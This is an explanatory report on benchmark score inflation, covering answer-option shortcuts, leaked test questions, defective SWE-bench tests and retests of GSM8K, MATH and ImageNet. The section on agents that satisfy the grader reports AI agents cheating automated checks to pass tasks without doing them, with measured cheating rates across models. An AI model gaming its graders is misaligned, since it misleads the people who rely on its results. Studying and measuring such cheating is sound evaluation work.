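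They then added a mirror image of each item by reversing the claim. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one, so each word now appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, which is chance. The mirrored items have the same topics and almost the same wording, so the new test is close to equally hard but lacks the flaw. Simpler models had averaged about 56% on the original test. Nearly all of the rise from there to 77% was inflation, which came from a better model finding subtler cues.

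### What changed after 2019

These models had all learned from examples from the same source as the test items, so they could pick up the writers' habits along with the skill. McCoy and colleagues checked how much the training data mattered by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the MultiNLI training set, which made it about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%.

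BERT may have achieved part of that success by memorizing templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them well, such as false inferences from clauses introduced by "unless", but scored zero on others, including sentences in the passive. On a separate set of short comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised its score from 28% to 73% where the shortcut fails. On longer comparisons, the score rose only from 26% to 33%. So the same model could do much better once the shortcut no longer worked on its training data, but the improvement varied widely across sentence types.

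*Power in Numbers* (2024) applied a similar remedy to SQuAD. It used GPT-3.5 to write five decoys for each question, then trained ELECTRA-Small, a small later model, on paragraphs containing zero to five of them. Training with four decoys per paragraph made the model robust to added sentences. Both results come from models trained against the attack, so they show that such training can fix the weakness, but not that general-purpose models had overcome it without that training. Test designers also tried to remove giveaways in advance from later tests such as WinoGrande and ANLI.

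Chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them learn from a much broader mixture of text, and developers often test them with few or no examples, which is how GPT-3 was tested on MMLU. This removes the easiest way for a model to learn the habits of one group of crowdworkers.

### Answering from the options, or without the picture

The options in a multiple-choice exam can still hint at the right answer. It may be longer or more carefully qualified than the rest, or two options may contradict each other, so that one of them is probably right. A model that has read thousands of exams could learn such patterns without training on this test. Researchers can check for this by giving a model the options without the question, which is how BERT scored 71% on the argument test. Poliak and colleagues recount an earlier case, from a test that asks for the right ending to a four-sentence story.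 A system took the record in 2017 by ignoring the story and judging the writing style of the two endings.

Better guessing from the answer options could explain only a limited part of the rise in MMLU scores. In the earlier formula for lucky guesses, S = A + g(1 − A), S is the score of a model that solves a share A of the questions and gets a share g of the rest right from the options. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so if it guessed blindly on the questions it couldn't solve (g = 25%), it solved about 25% of the test. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so it solved about 82% if it also guessed blindly, and about 73% if it had become good enough at picking answers from the options to get half of the rest right (g = 50%).

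Even in that case, the share of questions solved rose by 48 points, more than the published score did. For the options to explain half of the published rise, GPT-4 would have needed to guess correctly on about 75% of the questions it couldn't solve, using the options alone. Classifiers reached only 67% to 69% on SNLI, where they had hundreds of thousands of training examples and just three labels to choose from. The calculation assumes that the options help as much on unsolved questions as g implies, but the margin is wide.

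Questions about pictures have a similar weakness. A model can answer "What color is the banana?" with "yellow" and usually be right without looking. Gururangan and colleagues cite several studies from 2016 and 2017 which found that the leading systems for answering questions about images exploited patterns like this. They also cite a 2018 study in which models built to locate the object a phrase describes performed well even without the phrase. As with "Experts were sentient", some of these patterns reflect real knowledge, and a model needs the picture only when the banana isn't yellow. Image questions can't explain the big forecasting misses, though, because MATH and MMLU are text-only tests.

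### Agents that satisfy the grader

Newer tests often give a model tools and a task, and software then checks the result. Such a model, called an agent, may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often 20 models cheat in this way. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the French article *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports.

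These rates don't translate directly into score inflation, since a model may cheat and still fail, or cheat on a task it could have done honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect on scores for 22 models on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Older counts of cheating on other tests were far lower. Part of the difference may be due to reviewers missing cases. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its own rates as lower bounds for this reason.

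A score on an agent test therefore means little until someone has checked how the model got it. But newer models don't necessarily cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the newest models in Gray Swan's comparison, and Google's recent Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. This kind of cheating also appeared too late to explain the forecasting misses of 2022 and 2023. Minerva, for example, had no tools it could use to tamper with anything.

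### How far this reaches MATH

Most of the shortcuts above help a model choose among answers that the test supplies, whether labels, options or phrases in a paragraph. MATH doesn't supply any answers to choose from, so a model must produce the exact number or expression itself. A model that can't solve a problem therefore can't eliminate unlikely options, and its blind guesses rarely succeed.

Some hints remain, since small whole numbers are more likely answers than large ones, and a question may ask for a fraction or a sum of money. But GPT-2 had trained on MATH's practice problems, where it could have learned these patterns, and its best score was 6.9%. That score includes any problems it solved by doing the mathematics, so the patterns it found added less than 7 points.

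BERT's result on the argument test is a reason for caution, because a stronger model can find cues that a weaker one misses. But to explain half of the rise from 6.9% to 50.3%, such cues would have had to give the exact answer to more than a fifth of the problems. They would also have had to keep working when the wording or numbers changed, since Minerva did not do clearly better on the original versions of the 20 problems that Lewkowycz and colleagues altered. The grader doesn't check the reasoning, but correct answers reached through unsound reasoning added only about 2 points to Minerva's score.

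The larger forecasting error was therefore on MATH, which offered fewer chances for this kind of shortcut. Leaked questions could help a model on either test, since a memorized answer earns the point in any format.

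## How much can leaked test questions explain?

Unlike most other shortcuts, leaked questions could in principle explain any score. A model that had memorized the answers to all 5,000 MATH test problems would score 100% without knowing any mathematics. How much leaks explain in practice depends on how many questions leaked and how many points they added.

### How test questions get into training data

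Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can get into the training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's files from a public repository, or copy blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions that repeat the questions. The practice questions that developers use late in training may include some test questions. A developer may also add test questions on purpose to raise a score.

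Exact copies of test questions sometimes remain in training data even when developers try to remove them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the datasets. The Olmo team, which had reported a score on ZebraLogic, has since fixed the error.

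The researchers also looked for training examples that were worded differently from a test item but taught a model enough to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. This definition is generous because it includes unrelated examples from which a model would learn some programming. For instance, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate was another function that does the same thing.

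Their training experiments are more convincing, and show that leaks can raise scores even on questions that didn't leak. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not improve on a related test, but its scores there were little better than chance throughout. When duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

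### Practice on the same kind of question

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. For example, they can add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the mixture of training text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons.

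"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

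Leaked answers probably did not cause the newer models' original lead on MMLU. The researchers also ran MMLU without listing the options, and counted the option whose text the model rated most likely to follow the question as its answer. The lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1, even though a memorized answer should have helped in either format. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead until the researchers presented the questions as multiple choice. They then led by 11 to 12 points.

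So part of the apparent progress on MMLU came from learning how to take a multiple-choice exam. This didn't necessarily inflate the later scores. Many older models jumped from chance level to much higher scores after practice, which suggests that their original scores had understated what they knew. Anyone who extrapolated from those low scores would have been surprised by the later rise, part of which only corrected the understatement. The study can't show how much this contributed to the forecasting misses, because it compares models from before and after November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release.

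### How researchers detect leaks

The most direct way to find leaked questions is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters miss reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to duplicates they had found themselves, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. All the filters combined removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

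Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can check for leaked test questions by giving the model the start of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer set.

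A model can sometimes complete a question it hasn't seen, because a long opening can make the ending easy to guess. The 2025 AIME contest took place after both models were released, yet when given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen completed the text of 5 of the 30 problems and Llama did so for 3. Asking a model to complete questions can also miss leaks, since it may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question.

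*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter method that gives the model no part of the question it might recite. The researchers let a model answer one test question and then keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their answers and even a typo, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its text, any options and the answer all matched. A match is usually strong evidence of a leak, but finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data was free of test questions.

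Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the earlier ones leaked. But the later questions may be harder, so some researchers prefer retests, such as the one written for GSM8K. Comparing by date also misses gains from practice on the test's format, because that practice helps with old and new questions alike.

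### How large the leak would have to be

Suppose a model has memorized a share c of the test and gets all of those questions right. If it solves a share p of the rest, its score s is:

s = c + (1 − c)p

For example, if half of a 100-question test leaks to a model that can really solve 10% of such questions, it gets 50 points from memory and 5 from skill, for a score of 55%. Solving the formula for c gives the leak needed to produce any score:

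c = (s − p) / (1 − p)

The table applies this to MATH and MMLU, on the assumption that models' real ability never improved after the first published results.

| Score to explain | Starting score (p) | Share memorized (c) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH in 2022: 50.3% | 6.9% | 47% |
| MATH in 2023: 69.6% | 6.9% | 67% |
| MATH at 90% | 6.9% | 89% |
| MMLU in 2022: 67.5% | 43.9% | 42% |
| MMLU in 2023: 86.4% | 43.9% | 76% |

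For leaked questions to explain even half of the rise in MATH scores by 2022, a model would need to have memorized 23% of the test, or nearly 1,200 problems.

Two of the assumptions make the required leak look too small. Models sometimes get memorized questions wrong, and the questions that leak may be easier than the rest, so a model could have solved some of them without the leak. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

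The formula also assumes that leaks don't help a model answer other questions. Unlike the first two assumptions, this one could make the required share of leaked questions too high. Spiesberger and colleagues measured gains of up to 22 points on questions that hadn't leaked. If leaks had raised scores on the rest of MATH by that much, the share needed to reach 50.3% would fall from 47% to 30%.

### How much leakage researchers have found

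The available evidence on Minerva points to a leak far smaller than this. Besides the searches described earlier, Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the 62-billion-parameter version's answers with MATH's official solutions. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, or 3.2%, at least one of the model's 256 attempts was correct and closely matched the official wording. Most of these solutions were short, so some matches may be coincidence. If the model had memorized all 160 and was otherwise no better than GPT-2, it would have scored about 10%. Under the same assumption, its actual score of 43.4% would require a leak of about 39%, or 1,960 problems.

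*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives leak rates for four base models from 2026. Base models have not yet had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
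| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The highest rate for MMLU is 6.9%, compared with the 76% needed to explain GPT-4's score. These rates are minimums, and they don't show what GPT-4 had seen, since its training data is secret. But copies of MMLU had three more years to spread before these models appeared than before GPT-4 did.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the exception on MATH. It could complete 54.6% of the problems, more than the 47% in the formula, so a leak of the required size is possible. But a model can complete a question without having memorized its answer. Although Qwen answered 53.6% of the shortened problems correctly, it may have recalled the missing text and then worked out the answers. It came out two years after Minerva, so it can't explain why the 2022 forecast was wrong.

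### What a leak adds to the score

A leaked question raises a model's score only if the model remembers the answer and would otherwise have got the question wrong. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference, while about 100 copies raised scores to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Unlike these models, Minerva showed no clear drop on its 20 altered problems.

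Minerva was also more than 1,500 times larger than the largest of them, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so it might have needed far fewer than 100. But further training on fresh text weakened the copies' effect.

Rewording a question can hurt a model's performance less when the model has memorized a single fact than when it has memorized a whole solution. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created four-option programming tasks whose correct answers depended on facts that a model could learn only in training. Models that had not seen the facts scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Repeating each fact at least 32 times in training raised scores by 3 to 11 percentage points, and the gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks. The effect varied too much between models and tasks to give a standard correction for leaks.

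ERNIE's results on GSM8K suggest that a model's score can be only slightly inflated even when most of the questions have leaked. ERNIE scored 91.2%, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates as 17.2% by marking every leaked question wrong. But only 19.9% of the questions had no detected leak, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right. If they were as hard as the leaked questions, the leak added about 5 points to the score rather than 74. The true figure could be larger, because some of the questions counted as clean may have leaked undetected.

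### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both leaks, which raise scores, and defective tests, which lower them. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the change works and that nothing else has broken.

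OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as an improved version of the 2023 benchmark SWE-bench. Software developers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three people checking each one, to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes an audit of 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark. These were the problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

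- In 49 problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 7 had various other flaws.

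If these 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. That ceiling may help explain why the median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was too high.

The defective problems also helped expose leaks, because a model trained on the original fix may use names that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

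OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every problem, with up to 15 rounds of prompts for each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

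OpenAI didn't publish the share of problems that each model had seen, so it is unclear how many points the leaks added. But OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to its problems during training. It stopped reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same.

Scores kept rising, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97.0% as of September 2026, for Claude Opus 5. The model failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found defective. It may have remembered the original fixes or worked out what the tests required from the surrounding code.

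Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems had errors, but the 82 defective problems amount to 16%. To guard against leaks during the test, Epoch AI deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix, and blocks network access.

OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer leaks. Within eight months, the best score on the test's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. After a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were defective and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the problems, reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main fault. Weak tests raised scores by letting incomplete solutions pass.

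### Whether leaks grow over time

Leaks probably inflate newer models' scores more than older models', as the weak-tests explanation requires. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, and that larger models memorize more. Training datasets have also grown thousands of times larger since 2020, according to Spiesberger and colleagues, who expect leaks to increase unless filtering keeps pace.

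Test makers can guard against leaks by password-protecting their files, keeping the questions private, or adding a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the files. Some developers also search their training data for more than exact copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably prevent practice on the test format, and recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

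There is some direct evidence that leakage is growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two versions of the Chinese model Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on computer tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach but gave no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests checked.

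Newer models don't always depend more on leaks. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks by 16.6 points, but DeepSeek's by only 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3. The clearest cases of large leaks involve models released in 2024 or later, but Minerva and GPT-4 had already beaten the forecasts for MATH and MMLU by March 2023.

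## Did scores hold up when the tests were remade?

Researchers can measure score inflation without finding the leak or shortcut that caused it. They write a new version of the test, give it to the same models and see how far the scores fall. If weak tests explain fast progress, newer models should lose more points than older ones.

### What a drop can mean

To build a retest, researchers go back to the source of the original questions and repeat the steps the first test's makers took, from collecting candidates to rejecting bad ones. The difference between a model's two scores then has three parts:

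drop = overfitting + difference in difficulty + chance

A model overfits a test when it becomes tuned to that test's particular questions. This can happen because answers leak, or because developers try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 82% on the new one. With 10,000 questions, chance probably explains no more than one point of the eight-point drop. The rest could be because the model had memorized some of the old questions, or only because the new ones are harder.

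Researchers can tell which it is by comparing scores from models of different ages, but not from one model's scores. Developers had longer to adjust later models to the old test. If those adjustments produced the gains, scores on the new test should rise more slowly than on the old one, or not at all.

### New photographs for two image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger test with 1,000 categories of photographs. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years.

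For CIFAR-10, the team took 2,000 new images from the collection the originals came from, and two of the researchers labeled them, a job paid students had done for the originals. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the same period as the originals, paid crowdworkers to pick out the ones that matched their labels, and kept 10,000. They tested more than 30 models on the new CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on the new ImageNet. The table gives some of the results.

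| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (a pre-network method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (a pre-network method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model lost points, and the losses were large. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better models didn't lose more. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet, it came with about 1.1. From AlexNet to the best model, ImageNet scores rose slightly more on the new photographs (28.2 points) than on the original ones (26.4 points).

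Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder for the models, and showed how easily this can happen. ImageNet's crowdworkers look at a grid of candidate photographs and select those that show, say, a particular breed of dog. More workers select the correct photographs that are easier to recognize. The team built three versions of the new test from the same pool of correct photographs. In one version, workers had selected the average photograph 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original test, and scores were about 12 points lower than on the original. In the version with an 85% selection rate, scores were 3 points lower, and in the version with a 93% rate, they were 2 points higher.

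The researchers also give a simple mathematical illustration. Suppose each model has a skill s, each test has an average difficulty d, and the images in both tests vary in difficulty to the same degree. In suitable units, the expected score is

score = Φ(s − d)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Raising d by 0.45 turns a score of 85.6% into 73.0%, and 98.4% into 95.5%. These are almost exactly the CIFAR-10 results in the table. A single increase in difficulty, the same for every model, is therefore enough to explain why the weak model lost 12.5 points and the strong one only 2.9. There is no need to suppose that either had overfitted, or that newer models had overfitted less.

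People did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old ones, so the added difficulty affected only the models, and their original scores made them look closer to human vision than they were. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have missed any overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new test by the same amount. Neither problem would explain the rise in scores, because inflation would have to grow over time to produce it.

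### Fresh arithmetic problems

Leaked test questions are a greater danger for language models than they were for the image models of the 2010s. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for overfitting to GSM8K, the test of grade-school math word problems. The researchers' company, Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on a new version of the test, called GSM1k.

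Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out the problem if the answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems. In the last cut, it matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

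The team then checked that the two tests were equally hard:

- Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 of the new ones.
- Two models that developers had trained before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both.

Among the 63 models, Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral also tended to lose points. But GPT-4o lost only 0.2 points, and GPT-4 did better on the new problems, scoring 92.3%, up from 91.1% on the originals. The weakest model, a version of GPT-2, scored under 1% on both sets.

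The drops were real, but the best models, which set the records that forecasters try to predict, showed almost none. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept leaks away from that model alone. They think a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the test. Weaker models also learned a good deal. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

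Leaks explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores barely fell. The researchers suspect that some developers overfitted without any leak, by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on the test.

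Small drops for single models deserve little weight because they depend on the prompt's wording. With one prompt, DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and with another it scored 6 points lower. The comparison ended in July 2024, so it doesn't include the reasoning models that came later.

### Old problems with new numbers

An easier way to make a retest is to keep the problems and change their details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A template can change the length to 70 minutes, which makes the answer $36. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on both versions.

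The team, mostly from Apple, tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions. Phi-2 had one of the largest drops, from 53% to 41.4%. The weakest model, Gemma-2B, fell from 11% to 8.2%. Among the strongest, GPT-4o stayed at about 95%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7% and the smaller o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. The researchers took the overall pattern as a sign that language models can't truly reason and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

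Much of this evidence is statistically weak. There were only 100 original problems, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The team's significance test treated the original score as exact, and ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the study as an example of how not to compare two datasets. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The number of models that lost points is also inconclusive, because all 25 answered the same problems. If the numbers in the original problems happened to be slightly easy, nearly all the models would have lost points.

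Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. Their method did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only 8 models showed a change too large to be explained by chance. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the numbers stayed within a range the models could handle. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for half of the 8, which leaves a few small models with a real weakness.

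Mirzadeh and colleagues became better known for a harder version of their test, which added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and another model subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On this version, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and even o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

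A misleading remark makes a problem harder, so these drops don't measure score inflation. Some of the remarks may also have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude wrote new remarks, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each was irrelevant. With all the remarks included, GPT-4o's drop was close to the original one. On the 117 problems whose remarks passed the check, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

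GPT-5.5 kept only 12% of the problems and may have removed the most tempting remarks along with the unclear ones. The kiwi problem isn't very ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. But GPT-4o was one of the models in the 2024 study, so its near-perfect result on the filtered problems suggests that unclear wording caused much of the original collapse in scores.

### Altered versions of MATH

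The evidence on MATH matters most, because forecasters missed by the widest margin there. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students rewrite 279 of MATH's hardest problems in two ways. Simple changes, such as a new number, left the method of solution intact, so that set is a retest. Hard changes altered a few words so that the old method no longer worked, which makes that set a more difficult test.

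The researchers took 164 of the problems from MATH's published training set, which developers are allowed to train on, and 115 from its test set. The table shows scores on the 115 test problems for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.8% | 97.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
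| GPT-4-turbo | 59.1% | 53.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.1% | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

The best models lost nothing when only the details changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-turbo lost 6 or 7 points, but with 115 problems, that is only seven or eight answers. MetaMath-13B is an example of real memorization. Its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rose slightly on test problems.

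According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier project from 2024 that also varied the numbers in MATH problems found much worse results, with relative drops of 58% to 80%. The best model it tested was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that newer models are more robust. That can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4-turbo, from the same family as GPT-4, lost only about 2 points across all 279 problems. Differences between the two methods probably explain much of it.

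The hard changes lowered every model's score except MetaMath's on the test problems. In one original problem, three of the ten people around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit side by side, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must both sit next to the second. This lowers the probability to 1/36, because the second speaker has to be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered version in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

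Huang and colleagues call this a form of memorization, in which a model applies a familiar technique without checking that it fits. They read 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to it. If the 40% held across the full set, memorization would explain about 6 points of o1-mini's 16-point drop, and greater difficulty the other 10. People make this mistake too, and the researchers didn't test any, so it is hard to say how much of the problem is peculiar to models.

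### How much of the rise was inflation

Retests make it possible to calculate what share of an improvement was inflation. The calculation compares the rise on the original test with the rise on the retest:

inflated share = 1 − (rise on retest ÷ rise on original)

If the older model did equally well on both tests, this share is the newer model's drop on the retest divided by the rise on the original test. GPT-2, for example, scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k, while Yi-6B-Chat scored 43.7% and 35.7%. The rise from GPT-2 to Yi-6B-Chat was 42.8 points on the original test and 35.0 on the retest, so about 18% of the original rise was inflation. The same calculation for other pairs of models gives the following results.

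| Test | Older and newer model | Rise on original | Rise on retest | Inflated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, best model | 12.8 | 22.4 | none |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, best model | 26.4 | 28.2 | none |
| GSM8K | GPT-2, Yi-6B-Chat | 42.8 | 35.0 | 18% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2, GPT-4 | 90.2 | 91.6 | none |
| MATH, hardest problems | Claude 3 Opus, o1-mini | 48.7 | 52.2 | none |

Yi-6B-Chat is the worst case among the 63 models in the GSM1k study. Even there, more than four-fifths of the gain was real.

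A similar estimate is possible for the forecasting miss on MATH. The record rose 62.7 points, from GPT-2's 6.9% in 2021 to GPT-4's 69.6% in 2023. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 6.1 points lower on the altered test problems. If GPT-4's score would have dropped as much across the whole test, and GPT-2's not at all, inflation made up about 10% of the rise. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven answers to MATH's hardest problems. But GPT-4's score would have had to drop 31 points for inflation to explain half of the rise.

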